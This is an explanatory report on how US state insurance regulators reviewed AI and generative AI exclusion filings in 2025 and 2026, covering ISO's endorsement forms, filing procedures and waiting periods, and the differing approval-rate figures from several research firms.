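# How Florida, Connecticut and other state insurance regulators reviewed AI exclusion filings in 2026

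## What are AI exclusions, and who asked to use them?

An AI exclusion is wording in an insurance policy that removes coverage for claims connected with artificial intelligence or, in narrower versions, only with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In 2025 and 2026, American insurers asked state insurance departments to let them add these exclusions to the liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. States do most of the regulating of insurance in the United States, so an insurer that wants to change a policy nationwide generally has to submit the new wording to each state. The news site The Information reported that states had approved more than 80% of these requests by April 2026, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the figure.

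### The standard policy and who writes it

Most of the argument concerns the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the standard policy that American businesses carry against claims by other people. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, such as when a customer slips on a wet floor or a plumber floods the shop below. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which, according to the trade site My Construction Expert, includes defamation, invasion of privacy, the taking of someone's advertising ideas and some wrongs related to intellectual property. Neither part pays merely because a client lost money.

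A CGL policy provides broad coverage, subject to a list of exceptions. An endorsement is a document that the insurer attaches to the policy to change its terms, often to add exceptions. AI exclusions are endorsements of this kind, and the standard ones fit on a page.

Few insurers write their policies from scratch. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a business of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording, files it with the states and supplies it to insurers. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports about 2,000 filings in the year and more than 780 new or revised policy forms. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, from the construction lawyers at Cohen Seglias, puts the share of US property and casualty policies that rest on ISO forms at roughly 82%. ISO's wording can therefore reach most of the market, although each insurer still decides whether to attach an optional endorsement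 and to which customers.

Surplus lines insurers can usually use an AI exclusion without asking a state regulator, because states generally do not review their policy wording or prices. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, distinguishes these insurers, which have only limited authority to operate in a state, from admitted insurers, which hold a state licence and are fully subject to state law. States allow this lighter regulation because admitted insurers will not cover every risk. *What is Surplus Lines*, from the surplus lines trade association WSIA, mentions risks with unusual characteristics and risks for which no admitted insurer has a filed form. Customers of surplus lines insurers go without state review of wording and prices, and without state guaranty funds, which pay claims when an insurer fails.

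A surplus lines insurer can start excluding AI without telling a regulator, so counts of state filings leave out that part of the market. Some surplus lines insurers began excluding AI before ISO's forms took effect, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, the national association of independent insurance agents.

### Silent cover

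The typical business policy of the early 2020s does not mention AI. This omission tends to favour the policyholder, because a CGL policy pays for any injury of a type it covers unless an exception removes it. The insurance industry calls the result "silent" cover. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), lawyers at a firm that acts for policyholders, argue that AI is just another cause of loss. They say a policy that would pay for an injury caused by a faulty ladder should pay for the same injury caused by faulty software, unless an exclusion names the software.

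Lawyers who act for policyholders have an obvious reason to read existing business policies as covering AI, but many others read them the same way. CSIS describes these policies as "generally agreed to cover AI". Alana McMullin, an insurance litigator whom Jergler (2026) interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, said more cautiously that traditional policies *may* cover the risk.

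The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 gave the insurers' view in a clause-by-clause analysis of the new ISO forms. It explained that ISO's general liability policies were never written with generative AI in mind, and that the exclusions "clarify this intent". It also conceded that attaching an exclusion will generally reduce coverage, because nothing had specifically excluded the risk before. These positions are hard to fully reconcile, since an exclusion can only reduce coverage that already existed. The second fits the structure of a CGL policy better, because coverage depends on the type of injury rather than on which technologies the drafter considered.

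Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* compares AI to "silent cyber", when insurers worried that courts would make them cover hacking losses under policies that were not written with hacking in mind. Insurers worry about the premium because they do not charge for a risk they do not know they are covering. With AI, they often could not work out what to charge even if they tried, because, as CSIS points out, they cannot see which models their customers run, for what purposes, or under what controls. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Jergler that exclusions are also useful because an underwriter who cannot exclude the part of a risk that nobody can price may refuse to insure the customer at all.

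### The three ISO forms

ISO wrote three generative AI exclusions for its general liability programme. All carry the edition date January 2026.

| Form | Attaches to | Removes, where it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | the CGL coverage part | bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A); personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) |
| CG 40 48 | the CGL coverage part | personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) only |
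| CG 35 08 | the separate products/completed operations coverage part | bodily injury and property damage |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, applies only to Coverage B. Its one operative line removes that coverage for any injury "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples but is not limited to them. The Insurance Services Office's form CG 35 08 uses the same definition and the same "arising out of" link between the injury and the technology.

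The exclusions are broad partly because their operative line says so little. ISO's multistate filing also included exclusions for assault or battery and for human trafficking, which take a paragraph to specify who did what, such as negligent hiring, failure to supervise or failure to report. The AI exclusion specifies no such conduct, so it can apply regardless of who used the system or whether the policyholder knew. An injury can "arise out of" a model that a subcontractor used, or one built into a supplier's software. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, criticised the definitions for not distinguishing between a company's own AI tools and services it buys from someone else.

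The other feature is the phrase "arising out of". The law firm Shumaker warns that it is often broader than businesspeople expect and can apply even when AI is not the only cause of the loss. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the large insurance broker Gallagher, goes further and suggests that generative AI "anywhere in the causal chain" may be enough for an insurer to challenge a claim. An insurer might argue this, and it is unclear how far a court would agree, but the form has no words such as "solely" or "directly" that would rule the argument out.

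The word "responses" also makes the definition's scope unclear, because nearly every trained model gives some response to an input. A program that analyzes an X-ray and returns a probability of fracture has arguably created a response, though few people would call it generative. Cohen Seglias thinks the exclusion may be broad enough to bar claims involving any aspect of AI. That reading seems too broad, since the defined term is *generative* AI and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. Still, Verisk could have left out "responses" and referred only to "content". It told Big "I" that it had based the definition on existing ones from government sources and the NAIC.

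### One estimate, three forms

In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job. To see what each form does, suppose the job is a raised timber deck. A generative AI tool writes the estimate from the drawings, and its list of materials includes too few metal brackets. The crew buys and installs what is on the list. A year later the deck collapses under a guest, who breaks a leg and sues.

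Under a CGL policy with no AI wording, this is an ordinary Coverage A claim. The guest suffered a bodily injury, the contractor's finished work caused it, and the insurer defends the suit and pays.

With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can say that the injury arose out of generative AI, because the deck would have had its brackets if the tool's list had been correct. The contractor will reply that an experienced carpenter should have noticed. Even if that is true, it only adds a second cause, and the insurer does not have to show that AI was the only one. Gallagher similarly warns that if an AI-assisted shop drawing contains an error, the insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if project staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

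CG 40 48 does not exclude the guest's claim, because a broken leg is not a personal or advertising injury. It would apply if the contractor had also used the tool to write the cover letter sent to the client with the bid, and the letter had included a false statement that a rival's decks had failed inspection. The rival's defamation suit would be a Coverage B claim, which both CG 40 48 and CG 40 47 would exclude.

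CG 35 08 is the form most likely to confuse readers. Rosanes describes it as aimed at completed operations, the cover a contractor relies on after a job closes. However, the form attaches to a separate coverage part that some businesses buy only for products and finished work. A contractor insured that way would risk losing cover for the guest's claim. A contractor with a normal CGL policy would not need to look for CG 35 08, because that policy covers finished work under Coverage A, where the relevant exclusion is CG 40 47.

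The example also shows the limits of the exclusions. If the AI estimate was too low and the contractor lost money on the job, the CGL policy would not have paid whether or not the contractor used AI. If the deck fell because the timber was rotten, the estimate had nothing to do with the injury. Rosanes writes that a later claim "on that project" could fall within the exclusion, which is looser than the form's wording. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, whom Rosanes quotes, adds that the AI work has to *contribute* to the claim, though the contractor may still have to argue over whether it did.

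None of this is unusual in the building trade. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, in which cost estimating was the most common use of AI, at 24%.

### AI, generative AI and the insurers' own wordings

Insurers do not have to use ISO's text, and the best-known alternative predates it. The insurance group W. R. Berkley introduced that exclusion under the name "absolute". *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, an article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth published in National Law Review in May 2025, gives its full wording. The exclusion applies to any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Its listed examples include promises made by a customer-service chatbot and a failure to notice that somebody else's content came from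 an AI.

Further clauses apply even if no AI system did anything. One excludes claims over the policyholder's statements about AI. If a company with no AI product told its shareholders it had a sophisticated one, the policy would not cover the resulting lawsuit. Others exclude claims over violations of AI laws and over demands that the company investigate AI risks.

Berkley meant this wording for three specialist kinds of policy: directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which protects a company's leaders against claims over how they run it; errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes; and fiduciary liability insurance, for people who manage benefit plans. It was not written for the CGL policy, so it is not simply a broader version of ISO's exclusion, as some accounts present it. A CGL policy would rarely cover the shareholder suits that Berkley's clause on statements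 targets.

Berkley's definition of AI is also much wider than ISO's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The Hunton lawyers complain that perhaps only the most sophisticated AI engineers could make sense of it. The complaint is a little unfair to Berkley, which seems to have borrowed the wording. The first half follows the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, and the second half, on synthetic content, follows the definition of generative AI in President Biden's 2023 executive order. But governments chose those words to bring many systems under oversight, and in an exclusion the same breadth takes cover away from the customer.

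A broad definition of AI can help the customer when a policy covers AI instead of excluding it, because more systems are then insured. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, defines AI in its own AI insurance products as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action", Risk & Insurance reports. On its face, that would include a simple regression.

Hiring software may fall under an exclusion for "AI" but not one for "generative AI". Policyholder Pulse, a law-firm blog on insurance disputes, cites a class action against Workday in which the plaintiffs allege that its software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against them. A program that scores or ranks candidates makes predictions and recommendations, and Berkley's definition names both. Under ISO's definition, an insurer would have to argue that a score is a "response", or that the product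 also writes something, such as a summary of each candidate. Newer products often do write summaries, so the distinction is harder to draw than when ranking and writing were done by separate software.

The type of policy matters as much as the definition. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) places discrimination by an AI hiring tool under employment practices liability insurance or D&O cover. Adding CG 40 47 to a business's CGL policy therefore probably removes no cover for a hiring claim, but Berkley's wording on its D&O policy may remove a good deal.

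Other insurers' wordings fall between these two. By October 2025, some liability insurers were considering exclusions for all AI and others for generative AI only, according to *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025). The Insuraviews analysts found that many filings in early 2026 kept close to ISO's definition, while a growing number used their own definitions, which named large language models, image generators or autonomous agents.

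### Who filed, and when

ISO published its forms in July 2025. Rosanes counts six, which evidently includes forms beyond the three for general liability. According to Big “I”, insurers had asked for something of the kind. The proposed effective date for the general liability forms was 1 January 2026. The AI exclusions were a small part of a larger package. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) covers the rest, including a punitive damages exclusion, an updated war exclusion and a form requiring disclosure when an outside investor funds a lawsuit. An insurer that adopted the whole package had therefore filed an AI exclusion whether or not it was interested in AI.

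Insurers began filing the forms in August 2025. On 23 November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude liabilities from AI tools such as agents and chatbots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* summarises that report. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any claim from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims were likely to grow. The regulators had not yet made their decisions at that point, according to Recamara's *Major insurers seek approval to limit liability for AI-related claims*.

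The first exclusions took effect in January 2026, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February, by Trades Coverage's count. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that in April The Information named a second set of companies, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, that had sought to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies. The applicants were subsidiaries of these companies, according to CSIS, and one parent company can own dozens of insurers that each file separately. The companies may not have applied in the order in which the two news reports named them.

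Insuraviews reviewed more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Its list of the leading filers of generative AI exclusions included Liberty Mutual, Great American, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath. The analysts said the pattern looked like "a coordinated market adjustment". "Coordinated" is a strong word for a pattern that the ISO system produces by design. One body drafts the wording, and the largest groups file it the most times because they have the most subsidiaries in the most states.

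Filing an exclusion also doesn't oblige an insurer to use it. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which the insurer may attach to every policy, to a few risky accounts or to none. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. He co-founded Testudo, a start-up that sells separate cover for generative AI and so stood to benefit from wide use of the exclusions. In July 2026 Lam told Jergler that he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them. By then Verisk had announced plans for more generative AI exclusions, for farm policies and, in the second half of 2026, for the businessowners policy, the packaged cover that many small firms buy in place of a separate CGL policy.

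## How does a state review an insurance policy form?

When an insurer submits an AI exclusion, a reviewer in the state insurance department checks it against that state's insurance law. The reviewer mainly looks at whether the policy contains everything the law requires and nothing it forbids. The NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), a guide for the people who write and review these filings, describes form review as protection for the public. A business that buys a CGL policy can rarely negotiate the wording and may not read it closely until it has a claim.

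### Why the states do it

Form review grew out of problems with fire insurance. By the mid-nineteenth century, insurers in New England were writing their own fire contracts, and it was often hard to tell what a contract covered. Massachusetts adopted a standard fire policy in 1873, and New York adopted one in 1887. After a New York investigation that began in 1905 found abuses among life insurers, states also began passing laws on policy wording, and some began requiring insurers to get approval before selling a product.

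States are responsible for reviewing policy forms because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 makes the business of insurance "subject to the laws of the several States" (U.S. Code, 2023). Congress passed the act a year after the Supreme Court ruled that insurance was interstate commerce and therefore open to federal regulation.

The act also shields insurers from federal antitrust law to the extent that states actively regulate them, according to the NAIC. This matters for AI exclusions because many competing insurers take their wording from ISO. State review is part of the justification for letting them all adopt the same clause limiting what they sell, a practice that would at least attract questions from antitrust lawyers in most industries.

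### From submission to disposition

When an insurer wants to attach CG 40 47 to its CGL policies in a state that requires approval first, its compliance staff create a filing in SERFF, the electronic system that nearly every state accepts for policy forms and rates. (Florida runs its own system, I-File.) The filing contains the endorsement, standard data about the insurer and the type of policy, and any certificates or explanations the state requires. An insurance group can include several of its companies in one filing.

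The department first checks that the filing is complete, and it can reject an incomplete one without considering the wording. The Texas Department of Insurance rejected two wildfire risk models in June 2025 "due to incorrect name", according to its public list. The company refiled both under new numbers, and Texas accepted them the following month. Anyone counting rejections in such records therefore needs to check the reason for each.

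A complete filing goes to a reviewer, who usually sends the insurer an objection letter if there is a problem. SERFF has separate tools for writing objections, preparing the letters and keeping reviewer notes. Under the Washington Administrative Code (2008), a letter about a form that breaks the state's rules must give the reasons for disapproval, including the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions. The insurer must answer each objection separately and describe any change it proposes. To change the form, it attaches a replacement or a further endorsement that corrects the original.

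A reviewer of CG 40 47 might object to the breadth of the word "responses". The insurer could reply that the defined term already limits the exclusion to generative systems, file a narrower definition for that state, or withdraw the filing. If it files a narrower definition, it has to keep track of one state where its policy differs from its policies elsewhere, and court decisions about ISO's wording will be less help in interpreting that definition.

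The state closes the filing with a disposition. "Approved" and "disapproved" are fairly clear. "Withdrawn" is less clear, because an insurer may withdraw a filing when it expects a refusal or when its plans have changed. "Filed" is the easiest to misread. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance uses it for forms that the insurer certifies as compliant and may use 30 days after submission. The term means that the department received the form and does not imply that anyone there approved the wording.

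Anyone can look up the result on a public search page. Big I New York's *How to Search for Insurance Carrier Filings Using SERFF* shows insurance agents how to choose a state there and download its form, rate and rule filings. The state's public access law partly determines how much of a filing appears.

A filing that drew objections is usually more informative than one that went through smoothly, because the objections and replies show what worried the reviewer. Approval may come without reasons. The NAIC handbook explains that the department only needs to send a notice that the filing complies. Even if a reviewer thought hard about an AI exclusion before accepting it, the public file may contain little more than the form and a date.

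### Approval rules and waiting periods

States differ on whether an insurer must wait for approval before using a form. Under prior approval, the insurer may not use the form until the state approves it. Many prior-approval states have a deemer, a provision that treats the form as approved if the department has not acted by a deadline. Under file and use, the insurer must submit the form before using it but does not need approval, though the department can still disapprove it later. Under use and file, the insurer can use the form first and submit it within a set period. Some states take certain forms as informational filings, which the department only keeps for its records. Indiana and Missouri treat commercial forms this way.

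The NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a state-by-state chart, puts about 30 states under prior approval for commercial forms and about ten under file and use. The labels are a poor guide to how long an insurer waits. Suppose an insurer files the same AI exclusion in seven states on 3 November 2025, and no department objects or extends its deadline. The chart's rules then produce these dates:

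| State | Rule for commercial forms | Earliest date of use |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | use and file, within 15 days of the effective date | 19 October 2025, before the filing |
| Utah | file and use | 3 November 2025 |
| Mississippi | prior approval, at a monthly meeting | 21 November 2025, if approved |
| New York | prior approval, with a 30-day deemer | on approval, or 3 December 2025 |
| Colorado | file and use, with 31 days' notice | 4 December 2025 |
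| South Carolina | file and use, with a 60-day wait | 2 January 2026, or earlier with permission |
| North Carolina | prior approval, with a 90-day deemer | on approval, or 1 February 2026 |

In New York, a reviewer could approve the exclusion within days, and if nobody acts, the insurer can use it from 3 December anyway. In South Carolina, the insurer doesn't need approval but normally has to wait until January. An insurer can therefore be able to use a form sooner in New York, even though New York's rules sound stricter. The deemer also makes an approval in New York harder to interpret, because a form can become usable after 30 days even if no reviewer has studied it.

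Extensions can push these dates back by months. Georgia allows its commissioner 90 days and then another 90, so a filing made on 3 November could remain undecided until the following May.

Insurers also have a reason to file early, Big “I” explains, because filing starts the state's waiting period. A burst of filings may therefore reflect state deadlines as much as any definite plan to exclude AI.

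### One ISO text, many records

In most states, insurers can authorise ISO to file wording on their behalf. On 17 July 2025, ISO announced the submission of the package containing its AI exclusions (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). In August it sent out final copies of the endorsements but warned that it was not yet announcing their implementation anywhere (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Texas accepted a companion filing of rules for the new endorsements on 30 October.

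Some jurisdictions took much longer and had still not approved the package in early April 2026, more than eight months after ISO submitted it, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). ISO planned to withdraw one endorsement, on the definition of personal and advertising injury, from its filings in those jurisdictions. A state that later approved the package may therefore not have approved every form ISO first submitted.

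ISO's next general liability revision moved faster than the 2025 package. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) listed its submission on 1 June 2026 and reported that by 14 July ISO was implementing it in 48 jurisdictions, not including California and New York. The AI exclusions may not have caused the 2025 package's slower progress. That package also dealt with assault, human trafficking and punitive damages, and any of these could have worried a state that held it up.

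According to the NAIC handbook, an insurer that has authorised ISO to file for it can submit its own filing to use the material at another time, modify it or not use it. An insurer that accepts ISO's text and date may have little or nothing to add in states where ISO files for it. In other states, insurers use an adoption filing, which refers to the ISO filing instead of presenting the text as new. A record that mentions CG 40 47 may therefore come from an insurer that is adopting, delaying or rejecting the exclusion.

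The number of filings depends heavily on whether the companies in an insurance group file jointly or separately. To add the same one-line exclusion, a group with ten companies in 40 states would make 400 filings if each company filed separately in each state, but only 40 if they filed jointly. A list from the Mississippi Insurance Department (2024) shows three Amerisure companies using a single filing number to adopt ISO's revised loss costs, the part of the price meant to cover expected claims. That filing was about prices, but groups can also file forms jointly.

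Separate filings for different kinds of policy add further records. AAIS, another organisation that drafts standard wording, filed a supplement in Texas on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It submitted the supplement separately for homeowners, farms, commercial property and several other programmes, and refiled one of these submissions. AAIS withdrew the supplement in August and September 2025, so the Texas list has at least 11 withdrawn entries for essentially one proposal.

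### Grounds for refusing a form

State insurance codes list the grounds on which a regulator may refuse a form. The grounds vary, but they usually include wording that is contrary to law, ambiguous, misleading or deceptive. Some states add wording that is against public policy. Washington's statute also includes exceptions that unreasonably or deceptively reduce the risk the policy appears to insure.

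Washington's rule on exceptions is probably the most useful for a critic of AI exclusions. A contractor who uses generative AI in most jobs, and whose policy includes CG 40 47, may have much less cover than the main policy form suggests. But the insurer can reasonably answer that the exclusion is short, its title states its subject, and the policy still covers injuries that have nothing to do with generative AI. Whether the exclusion *unreasonably* reduces the cover depends on how broadly one reads "arising out of" and "responses", and a reviewer has to judge that before any court has ruled.

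In insurance law, "public policy" generally means principles that already appear in statutes and court decisions, such as the rule against insuring people for their own deliberate crimes. It does not normally allow a reviewer to refuse an exclusion just because they think it is bad for society. The usual tests do not require the department to work out who will pay people injured by AI, whether businesses can buy separate cover at a price they can afford, or whether the exclusion will slow the use of AI.

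Legislators can decide whether businesses should be able to buy a type of cover, and reviewers then apply that decision instead of making their own. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law that required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, with federal support for the largest losses. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on the resulting filings in November 2002, on the day President Bush signed the law.

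### What reviewers usually raise

Some evidence about everyday objections comes from *Analyzing insurance product filings with artificial intelligence and large language models* (Alvarado, Quiñonez and Brown, 2024), a paper from the consulting firm Milliman. Milliman used a language model to sort the objections in more than 5,000 filings from California, New York and Texas, made between January 2020 and June 2023. Lawyers, actuaries and former regulators then checked the topics. The filings were all for residential property insurance and included both rates and forms. The table below separates the most common topics by subject.

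| State | Policy wording | Prices | Procedure and choice of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | none | rate exhibits that are wrong or do not agree | waiving the deemer; missed deadlines; policies the insurer will not renew; underwriting guidelines |
| New York | marked-up copies of changed wording | effects on individual policyholders; effects on particular areas | failure to follow filing instructions |
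| Texas | form names, numbering and compliance with state requirements | actuarial support for rates and fees | wrong filing numbers when adopting another filing; underwriting criteria |

Only two of the 13 topics are mainly about forms, and neither is a dispute about whether an exclusion removes too much coverage. New York's reviewers ask for a marked-up copy so they can focus on what has changed since the last approved version. Texas checks a form's language as well as its name and number.

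This is consistent with form review being a legal and often clerical exercise, but it is weak evidence about AI exclusions because price is the main issue in many homeowners' filings. Regulators could raise quite different objections to a new liability exclusion. Alvarado and colleagues also rank the topics without saying how often each occurred.

Their findings on procedure probably carry over better. In California, nearly every filing in their study took longer than the 60 days after which it would have counted as approved, so the department routinely asked insurers to waive the deemer. (The NAIC chart gives 30 days for California policy forms.) An insurer that expects to deal with the same department for years has an obvious reason to agree, so the deadline is less of a guarantee than it appears.

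Departments also rely on "desk rules", the industry's term for interpretations and positions that a department usually does not publish and that insurers learn from experience. A state could apply a settled view of AI exclusions to every filing without issuing a bulletin about it. Outsiders would have to piece that view together from objection letters.

A state may disapprove a filing that raises too many problems, and the insurer then has to start again and pay new filing fees. That gives the insurer some reason to negotiate or withdraw first. Reviewers may therefore raise a fair number of objections even when they issue few formal disapprovals.

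### Lighter rules for business insurance

The NAIC handbook says that states often give priority to reviewing personal insurance, such as homeowners' policies, because they think individuals know less about insurance than commercial customers do. State laws are often stricter for personal insurance too. Alabama, New Mexico and West Virginia require prior approval for personal insurance forms but only file and use for commercial ones. South Dakota and Massachusetts exempt commercial forms from filing.

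Regulators and lobbyists have both pushed for file and use. In 2001, an NAIC working group approved a model law that would put commercial forms under file and use and give the commissioner 30 days to review them (Insurance Journal, 2001). ALEC's *Property/Casualty Insurance Form Filing Act*, a model bill from an association of mostly conservative state legislators and private companies, would extend file and use to personal insurance.

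Many states loosen their filing rules further for large buyers. Colorado does not require filing for "exempt commercial policyholders", Virginia exempts "large commercial risks", and Pennsylvania drops its prior-approval requirement for them. Since October 2024, Ohio has exempted commercial endorsements that an insurer writes for one particular risk. The usual argument is that a large company has a risk manager and a broker, and can bargain over its own policy.

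That argument is weaker for a small builder. The contractor with the collapsed deck is a commercial customer but may know no more about endorsements than a homeowner does. States with looser rules for all commercial forms assume that business buyers can look after themselves, so they give that contractor less protection. AI exclusions for general liability are aimed at business buyers of every size.

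Many state laws also let the regulator exempt forms from filing when it is impractical or unnecessary. For example, PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that Florida's regulator said insurers could use a drone endorsement from an earlier ISO package without filing it. The same form was part of a filing that ISO was implementing in dozens of other jurisdictions.

Almost none of this process applies to surplus lines insurers. If a state refuses an admitted company's exclusion, a group that owns both that company and a surplus lines company may be able to use the exclusion in a surplus lines policy without asking the form reviewer again. It can do so only for customers whom the state's surplus lines law allows the surplus lines company to insure.

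## How many AI exclusion filings were approved?

Three private firms have counted AI exclusion filings. They counted different things over different periods, so their differing figures could all be right. Wolfe Research found that states had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, Insuraviews found an approval rate of just over 41%, and Trades Coverage found that 58% of the exclusions on record were in force.

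| | Wolfe Research | Insuraviews | Trades Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counted | requests to exclude AI; press accounts give no total | more than 40,000 forms of all kinds | 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions |
| Period | up to April 2026 | 1 January to 21 April 2026 | up to 31 July 2026 |
| Result | more than 80% approved | more than 41% approved, less than 1% disapproved | 2,369 in force |

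### The 80% figure

Wolfe Research analyses listed companies for investors. Its finding became public through an exclusive story in The Information, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, which CSIS dates to 23 April 2026. The Information charges for its articles and Wolfe writes for clients, so the figures have spread mostly through other outlets' summaries.

According to PYMNTS, Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January. PYMNTS does not mention Wolfe, but valley.town's *인포스 위클리*, a Korean insurance newsletter, describes Wolfe's work as an analysis of thousands of regulatory filings. The survey was therefore a search through records, not a questionnaire for insurers or regulators.

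A Korean newsletter is weak evidence for the link to Wolfe, but there is some support elsewhere. Valley.town reports the approval rate alongside a 140% rise in AI lawsuits in 2025, and credits the Chinese news service Cailian Press. CSIS reports the same 140% rise and credits Wolfe, which suggests that the approval rate and the lawsuit figure came from the same research.

The ranking is based on the number of approvals, so it does not show that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland were the most willing to approve filings. A state that received twice as many filings as another could approve a smaller share of them and still rank higher.

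The summaries also don't give the total from which the 80% was calculated. "Thousands" could be the number of AI exclusion filings, or the number of filings of all kinds that Wolfe searched to find them. Trades Coverage's monthly count never rose above 413, so by that count insurers made at most about 3,700 AI exclusion filings in the nine months from August 2025 to April 2026. A total in the low thousands is possible, but 80% of 3,000, for example, would be 2,400 approvals by April, more than the 2,369 exclusions Trades Coverage found in force at the end of July. Both figures could be right if many approved exclusions had later start dates. It seems at least as likely that Wolfe's percentage is based on a smaller number of AI filings.

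It is also unclear whose requests Wolfe counted. PYMNTS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers and then gives the approval rate for "those requests", which would limit the rate to three insurance groups. CSIS attributes the requests more loosely to subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS mentions general liability policies, while CSIS mentions corporate insurance policies, which could also include umbrella, D&O and E&O cover.

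### What counts as one filing

Whether insurers file jointly or separately affects approval rates as well as totals. Suppose two insurance groups each have ten companies and sell in 40 states. One makes 400 separate filings, and every state approves them. The other makes 40 joint filings, and half the states approve them. The same decisions produce an approval rate of 95% (420 of 440) when counted by filing, but 75% (60 of 80) when counted once per group in each state.

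Liberty Mutual and AXA together accounted for almost 28% of the generative AI exclusion filings that Insuraviews found, according to Big “I”. If most states accept those two groups' wording, the overall approval rate will look high even if smaller insurers have more trouble getting theirs approved.

Trades Coverage keeps records by state, so one insurer can account for many of them. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. Divided among 60 insurers, Trades Coverage's 4,078 records would average about 68 each, or more than one per state. The comparison is rough because Trades Coverage's records start in 2025.

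A record may not be the same as a filing. The February peak that Rosanes reports is for "supporting filings". If each record were one filing, insurers would have averaged 340 filings a month from August 2025 to July 2026, or 82% of the peak. That pace would be oddly steady for filings that started from zero. More probably, one filing can support several records, for example when several companies in a group file together.

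The published percentages all count states equally, so a refusal in California counts the same as one in Wyoming, though it affects far more businesses. An approval rate of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of American businesses could find the exclusion in their next policy.

### What the 41% refers to

Insuraviews presented its figures in a webinar, which Big “I” wrote up for insurance agents. The presenters put the approval rate at over 41% and the disapproval rate at less than 1%, but it is not entirely clear what these are percentages of. Of the 40,000 forms, about 15,000 were exclusions, and only some of those concerned AI.

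The presenter who discussed the rates probably meant AI exclusions. She said disapproval is usually much more common for "new introductions like this", and that regulators were treating "these exclusions" as a standard way to manage risk.

However, other figures from the webinar may mix AI exclusions with exclusions in general. The presenters said that about 40% of generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies. Their breakdown of exclusions by policy type adds up to 13,858, which is far too many to be about AI alone. Umbrella and excess policies make up 5,498 of these, also about 40%. The match could be a coincidence, or someone may have applied the figure for all exclusions to the AI ones.

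The distinction matters because AI exclusions were a small part of what Insuraviews reviewed. Even at Trades Coverage's peak of 413 a month, insurers would have made only about 1,500 AI exclusion filings between 1 January and 21 April. If each contained one form, they made up less than 4% of the 40,000 forms. Whether states approved all or none of them would have changed the overall approval rate by less than four percentage points.

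If the rates concern AI exclusions, regulators disapproved fewer than 15 of 1,500 filings, or less than 1%, in nearly four months. The presenters also listed reasons for rejection, such as overly broad wording, so there were at least a few disapprovals. The low number may be less remarkable than the presenter thought, since insurers have reason to change or withdraw a form before a state formally refuses it.

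### Why "not approved" does not mean "rejected"

States approved 41% of the AI exclusion filings and disapproved about 1%. The other 58% were pending, withdrawn or recorded in some other way. Among the filings that states either approved or disapproved, roughly 98% were approved.

Many of the undecided filings had probably not been with regulators long enough for a decision. According to Big “I”, insurers filed 13,000 of the 40,000 forms in January, so they filed the other 27,000, about two-thirds of the total, in the 80 days before the count ended. If Insuraviews recorded the outcomes on 21 April, North Carolina could still have been considering any form it received after 21 January under its 90-day deemer.

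The company ZestyAI analyzed 20,183 rate filings from the year to 8 May 2026, as Recamara reports in *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds*. Regulators had objected at least once to 44% of them, and an objection added a median of 38 days to the wait. Personal auto filings took 9 days without an objection and 52 days with one.

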